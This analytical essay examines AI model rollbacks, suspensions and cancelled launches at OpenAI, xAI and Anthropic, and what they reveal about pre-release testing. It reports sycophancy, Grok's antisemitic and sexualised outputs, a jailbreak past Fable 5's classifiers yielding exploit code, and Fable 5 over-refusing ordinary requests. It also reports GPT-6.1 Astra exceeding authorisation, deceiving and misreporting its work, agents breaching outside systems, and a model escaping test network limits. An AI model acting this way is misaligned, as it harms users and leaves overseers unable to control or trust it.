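In the same week, OpenAI dealt with two sycophantic versions of one model. It withdrew the one that users were ridiculing and kept GG, whose flattery had caused less outcry, with edited instructions. A count of reversals would include only the first decision. Keeping GG may have been reasonable, since an older version would also have had faults, but it left a known defect in the default model used by hundreds of millions of people. GPT-4o remained ChatGPT's default until GPT-5 replaced it in August 2025, and OpenAI soon brought it back for paying users who missed it.

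The time to reversal in this case also depends greatly on which sign of trouble counts as the first. The rollback came about four days after the public complaints. But in March, Altman and other executives had received a flood of puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The rollback came at least four weeks after those emails, and it did not remove the March version.

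### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

In its May 2 account, OpenAI committed to adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, giving more weight to hands-on checks, sometimes offering an early "alpha" version to volunteers, and announcing even subtle updates. The most important commitment was to let problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and bad personality block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. The main public evidence on whether OpenAI followed through comes from its system cards, the reports it publishes on its model testing.

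The first promise had produced results by August 2025. The sycophancy section of the GPT-5 card reports offline test scores (lower is better) of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, 0.052 for the main GPT-5 chat model and 0.040 for the slower reasoning version. In early tests with real users, sycophancy was less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when it trained GPT-5. A model can learn to score well without becoming less sycophantic, so the scores may overstate the improvement. The drop in sycophancy in real conversations makes this less worrying, although OpenAI scored those conversations itself.

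Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media, a group that reviews media for families, and psychiatrists at Stanford University found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns over a long conversation. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found a significant improvement in its responses to simulated mental health crises, but a weaker response to people who felt addicted to chatbots. These outside tests support the claim that GPT-5 was safer for vulnerable users, but they don't show whether it still praised bad business plans.

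In October 2025, OpenAI published an addendum to the GPT-5 card, based on work with more than 170 mental health experts. Later cards include simulated long conversations about self-harm and emotional reliance, which address the weakness that the Stanford group found. However, the safety section of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) has no separate test for sycophancy, and the table of contents of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the models that became ChatGPT's defaults that August, lists none. OpenAI may still run the test internally, but outsiders can no longer compare the scores from one default model to the next.

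The blocking promise is the hardest to check. Several cards record an unfavourable result before a release that went ahead, including OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026):

| Release | Unfavourable result before release | OpenAI's explanation or safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 main chat model, August 2025 | Significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation | Another recent model scored similarly on the first; staff judged failures on the second to be of low severity |
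| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Possible rise in invented facts; slightly more misbehaviour as a coding agent | Possible false positives; nearly all the misbehaviour was of low severity |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | Significantly worse than its predecessor on gore and sexual content | An extra filter for sexual content; stricter limits for users who may be under 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Significantly worse than its predecessor on self-harm in simulated long conversations | No increase in undesirable responses in online tests; monitoring after launch |

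None of these releases clearly breaks the promise. A rule that blocked every statistically significant decline would stop many sound models. The GPT-5.5 Instant card compares eight categories of forbidden content. If those categories were independent, a model exactly as good as its predecessor would show at least one significant difference about a third of the time at the conventional 5% level. Also, most results in the table concern forbidden content, which OpenAI handled under separate rules before the GPT-4o episode.

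The GPT-5.6 release is the closest parallel to April 2025, because OpenAI again gave more weight to reassuring results from real users than to a warning from one kind of test. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of messages that failed to comply with OpenAI's policies tripled, from 3.3% for the previous default model to 9.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI deliberately made these conversations difficult, and GPT-5.6 Sol still did better on them than the default models from before June 2026. OpenAI also looked for harmful responses in its online tests this time, whereas in April 2025 it had relied on signs that users liked the model.

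However, online tests are poor at finding rare harms. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A test on 100,000 users would include about 70 such people, too few to reveal a modest increase in bad responses. People in danger of self-harm are presumably also a small minority. OpenAI does not report in that passage how many users its test included. It promised to investigate why the two kinds of test disagreed after the release.

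OpenAI does not say in any of these passages what score would have stopped the launch. Without one, an outsider cannot tell whether a developer weighed the evidence and judged the risk acceptable or would have gone ahead anyway. System cards also describe models that OpenAI released, so a launch blocked over the model's behaviour would usually leave no card. The cards alone can't show whether OpenAI kept the promise.

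OpenAI has mostly kept its promise to announce updates. Its *Deployment safety* page lists separate cards for incremental changes, including an October 2026 update to two of its GPT-6 models. However, OpenAI did not announce the accidental change to GPT-5.2 Thinking in January 2026 until the repair. There is less evidence that OpenAI has followed through on early testing. Nearly 200 partners tried GPT-5.5 before its release, but that is not quite the opt-in trial for ordinary users that OpenAI had described.

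The commercial pressure behind the original decision has persisted. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. One goal in a linked memo was to raise daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. That metric is close to the one that had favoured HH in April.

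### What a developer's own account cannot establish

Both companies explained the cause of their failure, but neither published evidence that would let others confirm it. In its first post, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In its second, it described several changes acting together and called this an early assessment. To identify the cause, OpenAI would have to retrain the model with each change removed in turn and compare the results. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2025) doubted that a targeted repair would be enough, because fully addressing sycophancy would take more substantial changes to how developers train models.

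Such an account also can't establish how much harm a defect did. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Those cases can't simply be attributed to an update that lasted a few days. The March version and the long conversations some people had with it may have mattered more. OpenAI was in the best position to find out, but it was not looking for such cases at the time.

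A rollback also removes the evidence that an independent investigator would need. VentureBeat reports that a developer, Tim Duffy, had created a public sycophancy test, syco-bench, by the time of the rollback. Anyone could run it on models that were still available, but once OpenAI had finished restoring the earlier version of GPT-4o, nobody outside the company could test the withdrawn one.

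## Grok's repeated corrections in 2025 and 2026

Google and OpenAI each promised better testing after a well-documented failure, and outsiders can only partly check whether they delivered it. Promises from Elon Musk's AI company xAI (since renamed SpaceXAI) are easier to check in one respect, because its chatbot Grok failed again within weeks of a promised fix. Grok has its own app and website, but most of its failures became known through its account on X, the social network that xAI owns. Anyone there can tag @grok in a post and get a public reply.

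### The prompt changes of February and May 2025

In February 2025, X users noticed an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spreads misinformation. xAI removed it. Fortune (2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin, the company's chief engineer, blamed a former OpenAI employee who had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He added that the system was working as it should, since users had been able to catch the problem because the prompt was open.

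An employee changed the prompt again at about 3:15 am Pacific time on May 14, according to BetaNews' *Elon Musk’s xAI admits Grok AI was manipulated*. Grok then began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated subjects. xAI reversed the change within hours and called it unauthorised. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that the company did not say what happened to the people responsible. xAI admitted that someone had "circumvented" its code review for prompt changes, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

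The company promised three controls, which Cheddar lists:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change.
- It would add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review.
- It would set up a monitoring team to respond to incidents at any hour.

These were sensible responses to what had gone wrong, and they gave outsiders something specific to compare with the next failure eight weeks later.

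### Sixteen hours in July 2025

On Friday, July 4, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". At 7:01 pm Eastern time that Sunday, xAI added lines to the published prompt, according to *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* (2025). These included instructions to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated.

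At about 11 pm Pacific time on Monday, July 7, 2025, xAI updated code "upstream" of the bot, which handles a request before the model sees it. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes how by Tuesday Grok was praising Hitler, calling itself "MechaHitler" and repeating stereotypes about people with Jewish surnames. xAI disabled Grok's replies on X at about 3:13 pm, some 16 hours after the update. KEYT reports that users could still talk to Grok in private, so this was a feature pause.

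xAI apologised for the "horrific behavior" in the early hours of July 12, Eastern time. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes much of its explanation. The update had accidentally reactivated deprecated code (code that xAI had meant to retire), which attached an old set of instructions to Grok's prompt. xAI's engineers removed parts of those instructions and reran the system to see which ones mattered. They blamed three lines. The first told Grok that it was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". The second told it to understand the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. xAI said that these lines had made Grok go along with whatever a thread already contained, including hate speech.

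In the same statement, xAI said it tests each new version of the Grok model by itself, then connects the model to the bot and tests the whole system, including the bot's prompt, its tools and its behaviour with the kinds of people who use X. It also said it follows standard test procedures before releasing changes to the bot, but it did not say whether the July 7 update went through any of them.

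Either xAI released the update without running the tests, perhaps because engineers regarded it as routine code, or the update passed because the tests included too few threads with extremist posts. xAI did test such threads afterwards, when it simulated the ones that had triggered Grok's behavior to confirm that the fix worked. It also said it had added pre-release processes and monitoring tools, but gave no details.

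### Whether the model was at fault

xAI stressed that the problem was independent of the underlying language model. That is true in the sense that it fixed the problem without retraining anything. But a model that starts praising Hitler because its instructions tell it to be engaging and match the tone of a thread has a weakness of its own. Musk's explanation on July 9 was closer to this view. PolitiFact quotes him as saying that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

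Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR in the report carried by Michigan Public that language models do not "precisely understand their system prompts" and are still predicting the next word. Someone who writes a line in a system prompt therefore cannot be sure how it will affect the model's behavior. The practical way to find out is to run the complete system with the same prompt and code that users will get.

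A rule that requires developers to test every new model would not have covered the July 7 update or the prompt edits in February and May, because none of these changes altered the model. For a product like Grok, pre-release assurance has to include every layer of the system that can change an answer.

### How well the explanation fits the record

xAI's account leaves out the lines that it had added to the public prompt about 31 hours before the update. It removed the one about politically incorrect claims on the Tuesday of the failure, which suggests that someone at the company suspected it at the time. *xAI and Grok apologize for ‘horrific behavior’* (2025) also reports that Grok was criticising Hollywood's "Jewish executives" soon after Musk's July 4 announcement. Any such posts from before 11 pm on July 7 must have had another cause.

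The retired instructions included a warning not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media", and Fortune reports that a prompt update two months earlier, in May, included a similar warning. If similar text was in use then without making Grok praise Hitler, the old and new lines may have caused the behavior together, as OpenAI suspected several changes had in its GPT-4o update. Outsiders can't tell, because xAI has not published the results of its experiments.

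One piece of evidence supports xAI. After the antisemitic posts, xAI deleted the line permitting politically incorrect claims from Grok 3's prompt, but the newer Grok 4's prompt contained it, according to The Decoder, an AI news site. MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* found the line still there after xAI's next round of corrections. If the line had been enough to cause the failure, Grok 4 should soon have produced similar posts, but no comparable incident followed. This is a weak test, though, because Grok 4 was a different model.

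The New York Times later tested the effect of the prompts by giving Grok the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates and asking it 41 political questions written by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. According to The Decoder, Grok would not say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 when it had the May 16 prompt, because it lacked neutral statistics, but it blamed the left when it had the July 6 prompt.

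That result shows that a few lines in the prompt can change Grok's answers substantially, though not that the July 6 edit caused the praise for Hitler. The change is also easy to detect, since reporters detected it from outside the company. xAI could run the same 41 questions before every prompt change and have someone read the differences.

The Decoder doubts that the earlier changes were accidents and suggests xAI may have been steering Grok deliberately. It reports that Grok's answers about Musk and Trump stayed softer even after xAI removed the February line. There is no proof that xAI's leaders ordered that line or the one in May. Before the July 6 edit, however, Musk had publicly promised to change Grok's answers after accusing it of "parroting legacy media". Reviewing prompt changes can stop an employee from acting alone but offers little protection against an instruction the company's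 owner wants.

### More faults within days

On July 15, xAI disclosed two further faults in Grok 4 in a statement quoted in Willison (2025). When users asked for its surname, Grok had none, so it searched the web, found a viral meme about the previous week's failure and answered "MechaHitler". When users asked what it thought about a topic, it searched for what xAI or Musk had said and aligned its answer with that. xAI edited the prompt to correct both faults.

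Neither question is obscure. The surname fault also shows that deleting the offending posts did not fully undo the first failure, because the coverage was still online and a model that searches the web could find it.

### The sexualised images of January 2026

In late December 2025, many X users began asking Grok to alter photographs of real people, mostly women, to show them in bikinis or transparent clothes. AI Forensics, a research group, studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok in the week to January 1. It found that 53% of the images showed people in minimal attire and 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* (2026). The 2% figure is approximate because a Google model estimated the ages. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts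 the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more, citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate.

The problem was not new. Journalists had reported in May 2025 that Grok would undress women in photographs on request. Once the trend became a scandal, X and xAI restricted the feature in several steps:

- Around the new year, they removed the media tab from Grok's account, as Gamereactor's *Ofcom escalates Grok probe* notes. Grok was still producing sexualised images on January 7, according to Jaruszewski (2026), in *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes*.
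- On January 9, they stopped Grok's account from posting images for anyone who wasn't a paying subscriber. All users could still make the same pictures with X's "Edit image" button or on Grok's own app and website.
- On January 14, they announced that X users could no longer use Grok to put real people in revealing clothes. Reporters found on January 26 that verified X users, and people using the app and website, still could.
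- By March 19, they had limited the image tool on the app and website to paying subscribers. In June, Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women.

Each step covered one route to the images or one group of users. The first three left at least one other route open, and a payment requirement deters some people without making the feature safer. Anyone checking such a fix has to try every route. Common Sense Media (2026) did so in its January review of the risks to teenagers, which covered the mobile app, the website and the X account separately.

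Some governments accepted X's assurances quickly. Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10, Malaysia on January 11, and the Philippines on January 16. The Philippines lifted its ban on January 21 after xAI committed to removing certain tools, and Malaysia restored access on January 23 after X announced extra safeguards. Reporters could still produce the images on January 26, though the restrictions may have differed between countries.

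The slower investigations focus more on what X did before the scandal. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation on January 12, partly to determine whether X had updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to the service (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) reports that by October 14 the investigation had reached its decision phase and Grok had new restrictions. It also mentions a Reuters test in which Grok still produced such images.

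The European Commission ordered X in January to keep all its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*. It then opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to identify and limit risks to their users. Vergnolle writes that X had filed three risk reports under that law without assessing Grok in any of them. The investigation was still open on December 3, 2026. That week, an EU ban on AI tools for making nude images of real people without their consent took effect. Mejor Informado's *UE prohíbe deepfakes sexuales sin consentimiento y regula apps* attributes the ban to the outrage over Grok. Canada's privacy commissioner concluded in June that Grok's image generation had broken the country's privacy law.

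### Whether the failures share a cause

| Episode | What was at fault | What is known about approval | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | A line in the system prompt | One employee's edit got through review | X users |
| May 2025 | A line in the system prompt | An employee bypassed review | X users |
| July 2025 | Old instructions added by upstream code | xAI has not said who reviewed or tested the update | xAI's staff by its own account, though it also credited users |
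| January 2026 | Few limits on editing photographs of real people | No sign of an unauthorised change | X users and journalists |

In each of the three failures of 2025, inadequately tested text reached Grok and changed its public responses. Weak change control is the most likely shared cause, though xAI disputes the pattern and, according to The Decoder, called the July failure an isolated incident.

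The image scandal had a different cause. Grok did what its users asked, and the company had not put adequate limits on a feature whose misuse was easy to foresee. As far as is known, nobody bypassed a review or reactivated old code. A proper risk assessment before launch might have prevented the scandal, but better review of prompt changes would not have.

All four failures were detected late. In its first response to the July failure, xAI thanked "the millions of users on X" for helping it identify problems quickly, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). xAI has also made this reliance on users part of its official safety policy. Its risk framework (xAI, 2025), published that August, six weeks after the MechaHitler posts, presented Grok's availability on X as an example of evaluating a model in the real world and reducing risks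 in real time. xAI repeated the passage in a new version dated December 31, when the requests to undress women were already spreading.

### Why a repeated failure is stronger evidence

A single reversal may reflect bad luck, poor testing or close monitoring. Once a developer promises a fix, outsiders can narrow the possibilities because they can expect that kind of failure to be rare. If it happens again, the fix probably didn't work.

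Suppose, using invented figures, that an effective fix leaves a 5% chance of a similar failure in the next year and an ineffective one leaves a 50% chance. An observer who initially gives the fix even odds of being effective, and then sees a second failure, should put the probability that it was ineffective at about 91%. A year without a second failure is weaker evidence and would raise the observer's confidence in the fix only from 50% to about 66%. In the earlier example, an observer could not tell developers A and B apart from one reversal.

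The calculation applies only if the fix was supposed to prevent the second failure. xAI could argue that its May controls did not fail in July, because the harmful text arrived through other code and nobody is known to have bypassed prompt review. But that would mean xAI had fixed only the route the May change took, and not the underlying problem that untested instructions could reach Grok.

The promised monitoring did not clearly work either. By xAI's account, its staff first saw the undesired replies on the morning of July 8, although the update had gone live at 11 p.m. on July 7 and a team should have been on duty all night. The bad replies may have been rare overnight, and xAI has not said when the first one appeared. Even so, at least three hours passed after staff noticed the problem before they switched the replies off.

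Publishing the prompts worked better. By 6 am Eastern time on July 8, Political Wire's *Musk’s AI Model Updated to Be More ‘Politically Incorrect’* (2025) had relayed a report on the new lines in the prompt. But readers of the published prompt could not see the old instructions that xAI later blamed, because separate code had added them.

X and xAI repeatedly failed to fix the image problem. In January they announced restrictions that left other routes to the same images open, and users and reporters found those routes within days. These failed fixes are stronger evidence of poor assurance than the original defect, because by then the company knew exactly what it had to test. They don't show whether the July fix worked, since the failures were so different.

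### The effect of working in public

The best defense of xAI is that Grok's faults are unusually easy to see. Grok answers publicly on X, where people take screenshots of anything shocking, whereas ChatGPT answers in private conversations, and OpenAI took months to learn how badly some of them had gone. xAI also publishes its prompts, so reporters can find changes that a more secretive company would keep to itself. In the earlier model, working in public raises d (the chance of detection), so xAI's record would look worse than an equally careful competitor's.

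Grok also operates under harder conditions than most chatbots because it replies in threads written by hostile users, who are sometimes trying to provoke it. In July 2025, neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into more extreme replies.

Both points are good reasons not to rank xAI against other developers by its number of scandals. They do less to explain why Grok's faults recurred, because recurrence is measured against a developer's own record. Grok was about as visible in July as in May, so visibility cannot explain why a new control failed. Attention does grow after a scandal, and some later faults, such as the surname answer, might otherwise have gone unnoticed. But praise for Hitler on a public account would have drawn attention anyway.

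xAI's job should also have been easier in January because its staff did not need to search for the defect. The images were appearing publicly on the company's own platform, and users were complaining about them. X still took at least two weeks to announce a ban on the requests for all its users, and even then the feature kept working elsewhere.

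## Reversals that a simple count would misread

Google, OpenAI and xAI each reversed a release because a product had failed in public, and each company initiated the reversal itself. A government order took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 offline for nearly three weeks in June 2026, and few users would ever have encountered the fault behind it. A simple count would still include that suspension as one more reversal. The count would omit a launch that OpenAI cancelled on safety grounds that September, and it might include OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o in 2025, which was unrelated to any new defect.

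### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic gave it stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that appear to seek help with a cyberattack.

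On June 12, the US government applied export controls to both models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and barred foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, this was the first time a government intervention had led a developer to suspend general access to a model.

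The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had used prompts to get past Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic maintains that the technique gave attackers nothing new. In its own tests, three less capable models (Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7) found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin, and it says the technique unblocked only requests within that margin.

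The government cited national security. The best argument for acting fast rests on Anthropic's own description of the two models. If safeguards are all that separates Fable 5 from Mythos 5, a broad enough bypass would give the public something close to Mythos 5. On June 12, officials had little basis for judging how broad this one was. Anthropic, Amazon and the government then spent about two weeks reviewing the evidence. If officials had waited for the result and the bypass had turned out to be serious, attackers would have had those two weeks to use it.

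The government could also point to results. Anthropic built a better classifier during the suspension. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that the negotiations had produced "significant progress" and that Anthropic was committed to working with the government on standards for security assessments. In a September post quoted by TheWrap, President Trump said his administration had stopped people in AI from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as an example. The quoted passage does not mention Fable 5.

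The order was poorly suited to its purpose, though. An American criminal could have used the bypass as easily as a foreign one, so an order limited to foreign nationals would have left part of the risk in place even if Anthropic had been able to comply fully. The order also followed a dispute in which the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in February, after the company refused to supply a model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. *Fable's Return and Fallout* gives that dispute as background and does not claim that it influenced the order.

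### Whether the bypass counts against Anthropic's testing

Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is good evidence that Amazon's results were harmless, but weaker evidence that the technique is harmless. If the vulnerabilities in the report were easy to find, weaker models would find them whether or not the technique could unlock Fable 5's most dangerous abilities. A better test would apply the technique to problems that only Mythos 5 can solve. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos 5, but it does not describe such a test.

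According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". Because the same department had imposed the controls, this praise would be surprising if the original safeguards had been careless. It would be stronger evidence if CAISI published its results.

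Even on Anthropic's account, the safeguards let through something they should have blocked, and outsiders discovered this within three days of the launch. However, Anthropic had doubled the number of staff working on the problem in the month before release, and it had said at launch that probably no model can resist every bypass. If so, a single bypass is weak evidence about the quality of a developer's testing. A regulator would learn more from how serious the bypass was and how hard the researchers had to work to find it. On the available evidence, this was a small failure of pre-release assurance. The suspension lasted 19 days because the review and negotiations took that long, so its length makes the failure look larger than it was.

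Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but an attacker who can keep trying could still get through. If the classifier blocked exactly 99% of attempts and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic adds that whatever gets through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. It also looks for patterns of misuse afterwards, which should catch some people who try 100 times.

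The repair made the product worse for honest users. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding, which then go to the less capable Opus 4.8. Some users also complained that Fable 5 now refused basic questions about biology. Anthropic was still loosening its safeguards five months later. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports the company's claim that Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer legitimate requests than Fable 5.1. Because this comparison starts from a later model, it doesn't show whether legitimate requests were blocked as rarely as they had been on June 9.

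### Who should decide on a suspension

Anthropic argues that there is no agreed way to rate how serious a bypass is, so developers don't know which to fix first and governments don't know when to step in. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it is drafting a scale with four criteria: how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could obtain it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion. Anthropic has not published scores for the other three.

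A scale written by developers could easily be too lenient on them. Anthropic accepts that voluntary standards are not enough and wants strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. DeepLearning.AI is more sceptical of government and questions whether governments should intervene in releases at all, since companies might capture the process and only a few models would get through. If governments do intervene, it wants a predictable process. DeepLearning.AI's founder, Andrew Ng, sits on Amazon's board, which the article discloses.

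A developer knows its model best but loses revenue every day the model is offline, while a government loses no revenue but knows less about the model and may have other quarrels with the company. It therefore seems sensible to let either of them suspend a model in an emergency, provided that someone independent of both then scores the bypass within days. If that had happened in June, the suspension might have been much shorter, or the public might have had better evidence that it needed to last as long as it did.

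A regulator that counts reversals can learn almost nothing from a forced suspension about w, the chance that a developer reverses a release once it knows of a defect. The one reversal on Anthropic's record reflects the government's caution more than its own. Anthropic considered the bypass minor, and if the government hadn't forced the suspension, it would probably have updated the classifier while the model kept running, and the count would have stayed at zero.

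If forced reversals were left out, a developer could keep its record clean by waiting for an order. It would be better to record them separately and note what the developer knew and did before the order came. Anthropic had at most three days before its order, while X and xAI had known about Grok's sexualised images for weeks when Indonesia blocked the chatbot.

The Fable 5 suspension was only partly forced, since the order covered foreign nationals and Anthropic extended the suspension to everyone else. A competitor that already checked its users' nationality could have kept serving its American customers. The same fault would then have counted as a partial restriction for the competitor and a full suspension for Anthropic.

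### The cancelled launch of GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most capable model, in October as planned. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorisation, or for how it reports its work to users. An agent that goes beyond its scope does things the user hasn't authorised, such as deleting a colleague's files to make room for its own.

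Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, in *OpenAI отмени пускането на новия си модел GPT-6.1 Astra*, also relays the Journal's reporting. It adds that the model did better than earlier ones on complex tasks without human help, but that it also carried on without permission, at times using outside tools and services when that could be dangerous.

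These faults were in an area where OpenAI had just claimed progress. It had called the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, its "most aligned model yet" and reported that Astra produced unintended outcomes 89% less often than GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of mistakes such as deleting data or exposing confidential information. So OpenAI had a recent baseline for this kind of behaviour, and it cancelled a more capable model that fell short. The cancellation is also the clearest public sign that OpenAI has, at least once, kept the promise it made after the GPT-4o rollback to let problems such as deception block a launch.

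A release cancelled before launch is not a reversal, because the public never had the model. A count of reversals would therefore miss both the cancellation and the improvement in testing it may reflect. If developer B in the earlier example began cancelling half of its defective releases before launch, its expected reversals would halve and users would be better protected. Its expected reversals would also halve if B kept releasing all of them and became half as willing to act on the defects it detected, but this would harm users.

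Independent experts welcomed the decision but did not want to rely on OpenAI to make it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford calls it "great news" that companies will stop a release and asks for independent oversight of how they make such decisions. He also warns that training a model to pass the tests it failed may leave the underlying problem unsolved. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield considers the decision one small step and wants governments to set enforceable limits. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compares the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail and finds it odd that anyone would debate releasing it. He adds that the published information does not show how likely this model was to cause harm.

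OpenAI also had reasons to be unusually careful that month. Its agents had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* describes a lawsuit by the state of Florida and an apology to Australia, where OpenAI's models had accessed four government websites without authorisation. Another scandal would have been very damaging. The cancellation shows that OpenAI will stop a launch while regulators are watching closely, but it is weaker evidence of what the company would do under less scrutiny.

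OpenAI had also suspended training of its most powerful models because one of them exploited a flaw in its network settings to get answers from an outside chatbot during a test. The Korea Times notes that the model was not GPT-6.1 Astra. The pause wasn't a reversal either, since it took nothing away from users.

The cancellation covered only part of the GPT-6.1 family. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) lists two other members, GPT-6.1 Sol and Terra, among the replacements for OpenAI's older models. OpenAI also kept the base model behind GPT-6.1 Astra for use in later versions.

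### What OpenAI released instead

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, seven weeks after the cancellation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that by then the company had cut off its most capable models' internet access and resumed training them.

According to OpenAI's summary of its safety tests, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller Sol model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". This problem is similar to one of the two faults that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra.

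OpenAI may have judged the new fault much milder, and failing to mention an obstacle is less serious than lying about an action. But the quoted comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't show how much better GPT-6.2 is than the model OpenAI rejected. To check whether OpenAI had applied the same standard to both models, a regulator would need scores for GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 on the same tests, and the score OpenAI considers good enough. Without those scores, a regulator could give a developer credit for cancelling a model in September even if it released one with a similar weakness in November.

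### The removal and return of GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and OpenAI soon restored the model for paying subscribers. It later retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and TecAdmin's calendar lists January 14, 2027 as the date the last versions leave the API.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o because it had a successor, and brought it back because users missed it. Neither step was a response to a newly discovered safety defect. Restoring GPT-4o may even have made ChatGPT less safe, since it was more sycophantic than its successor and some of the users who wanted it back had presumably grown attached to its flattery.

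An analyst could count the episode as one reversal by treating the removal as a withdrawal, or as two by also treating the restoration as a partial rollback of GPT-5. The most sensible count is zero, because the removal was a retirement and the restoration undid that retirement, not a release.

The protests have continued with newer models. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol would leave ChatGPT on December 23, 2026, under its practice of retiring models two generations back to free computing power. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model's demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026) quotes users who call the change "painful". Some complaints are practical. One user called GPT-5.6 Sol the only model usable for cybersecurity research, and another called it the last great writing model. They may be right about their own work, but the old model's usefulness is not evidence that the developer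 tested the new one badly.

Retirements would also far outnumber reversals in any count that included them. OpenAI scheduled six models for removal from its API on December 11, 2026 alone, nearly as many as the number of reversals expected from developer A or B in four years.

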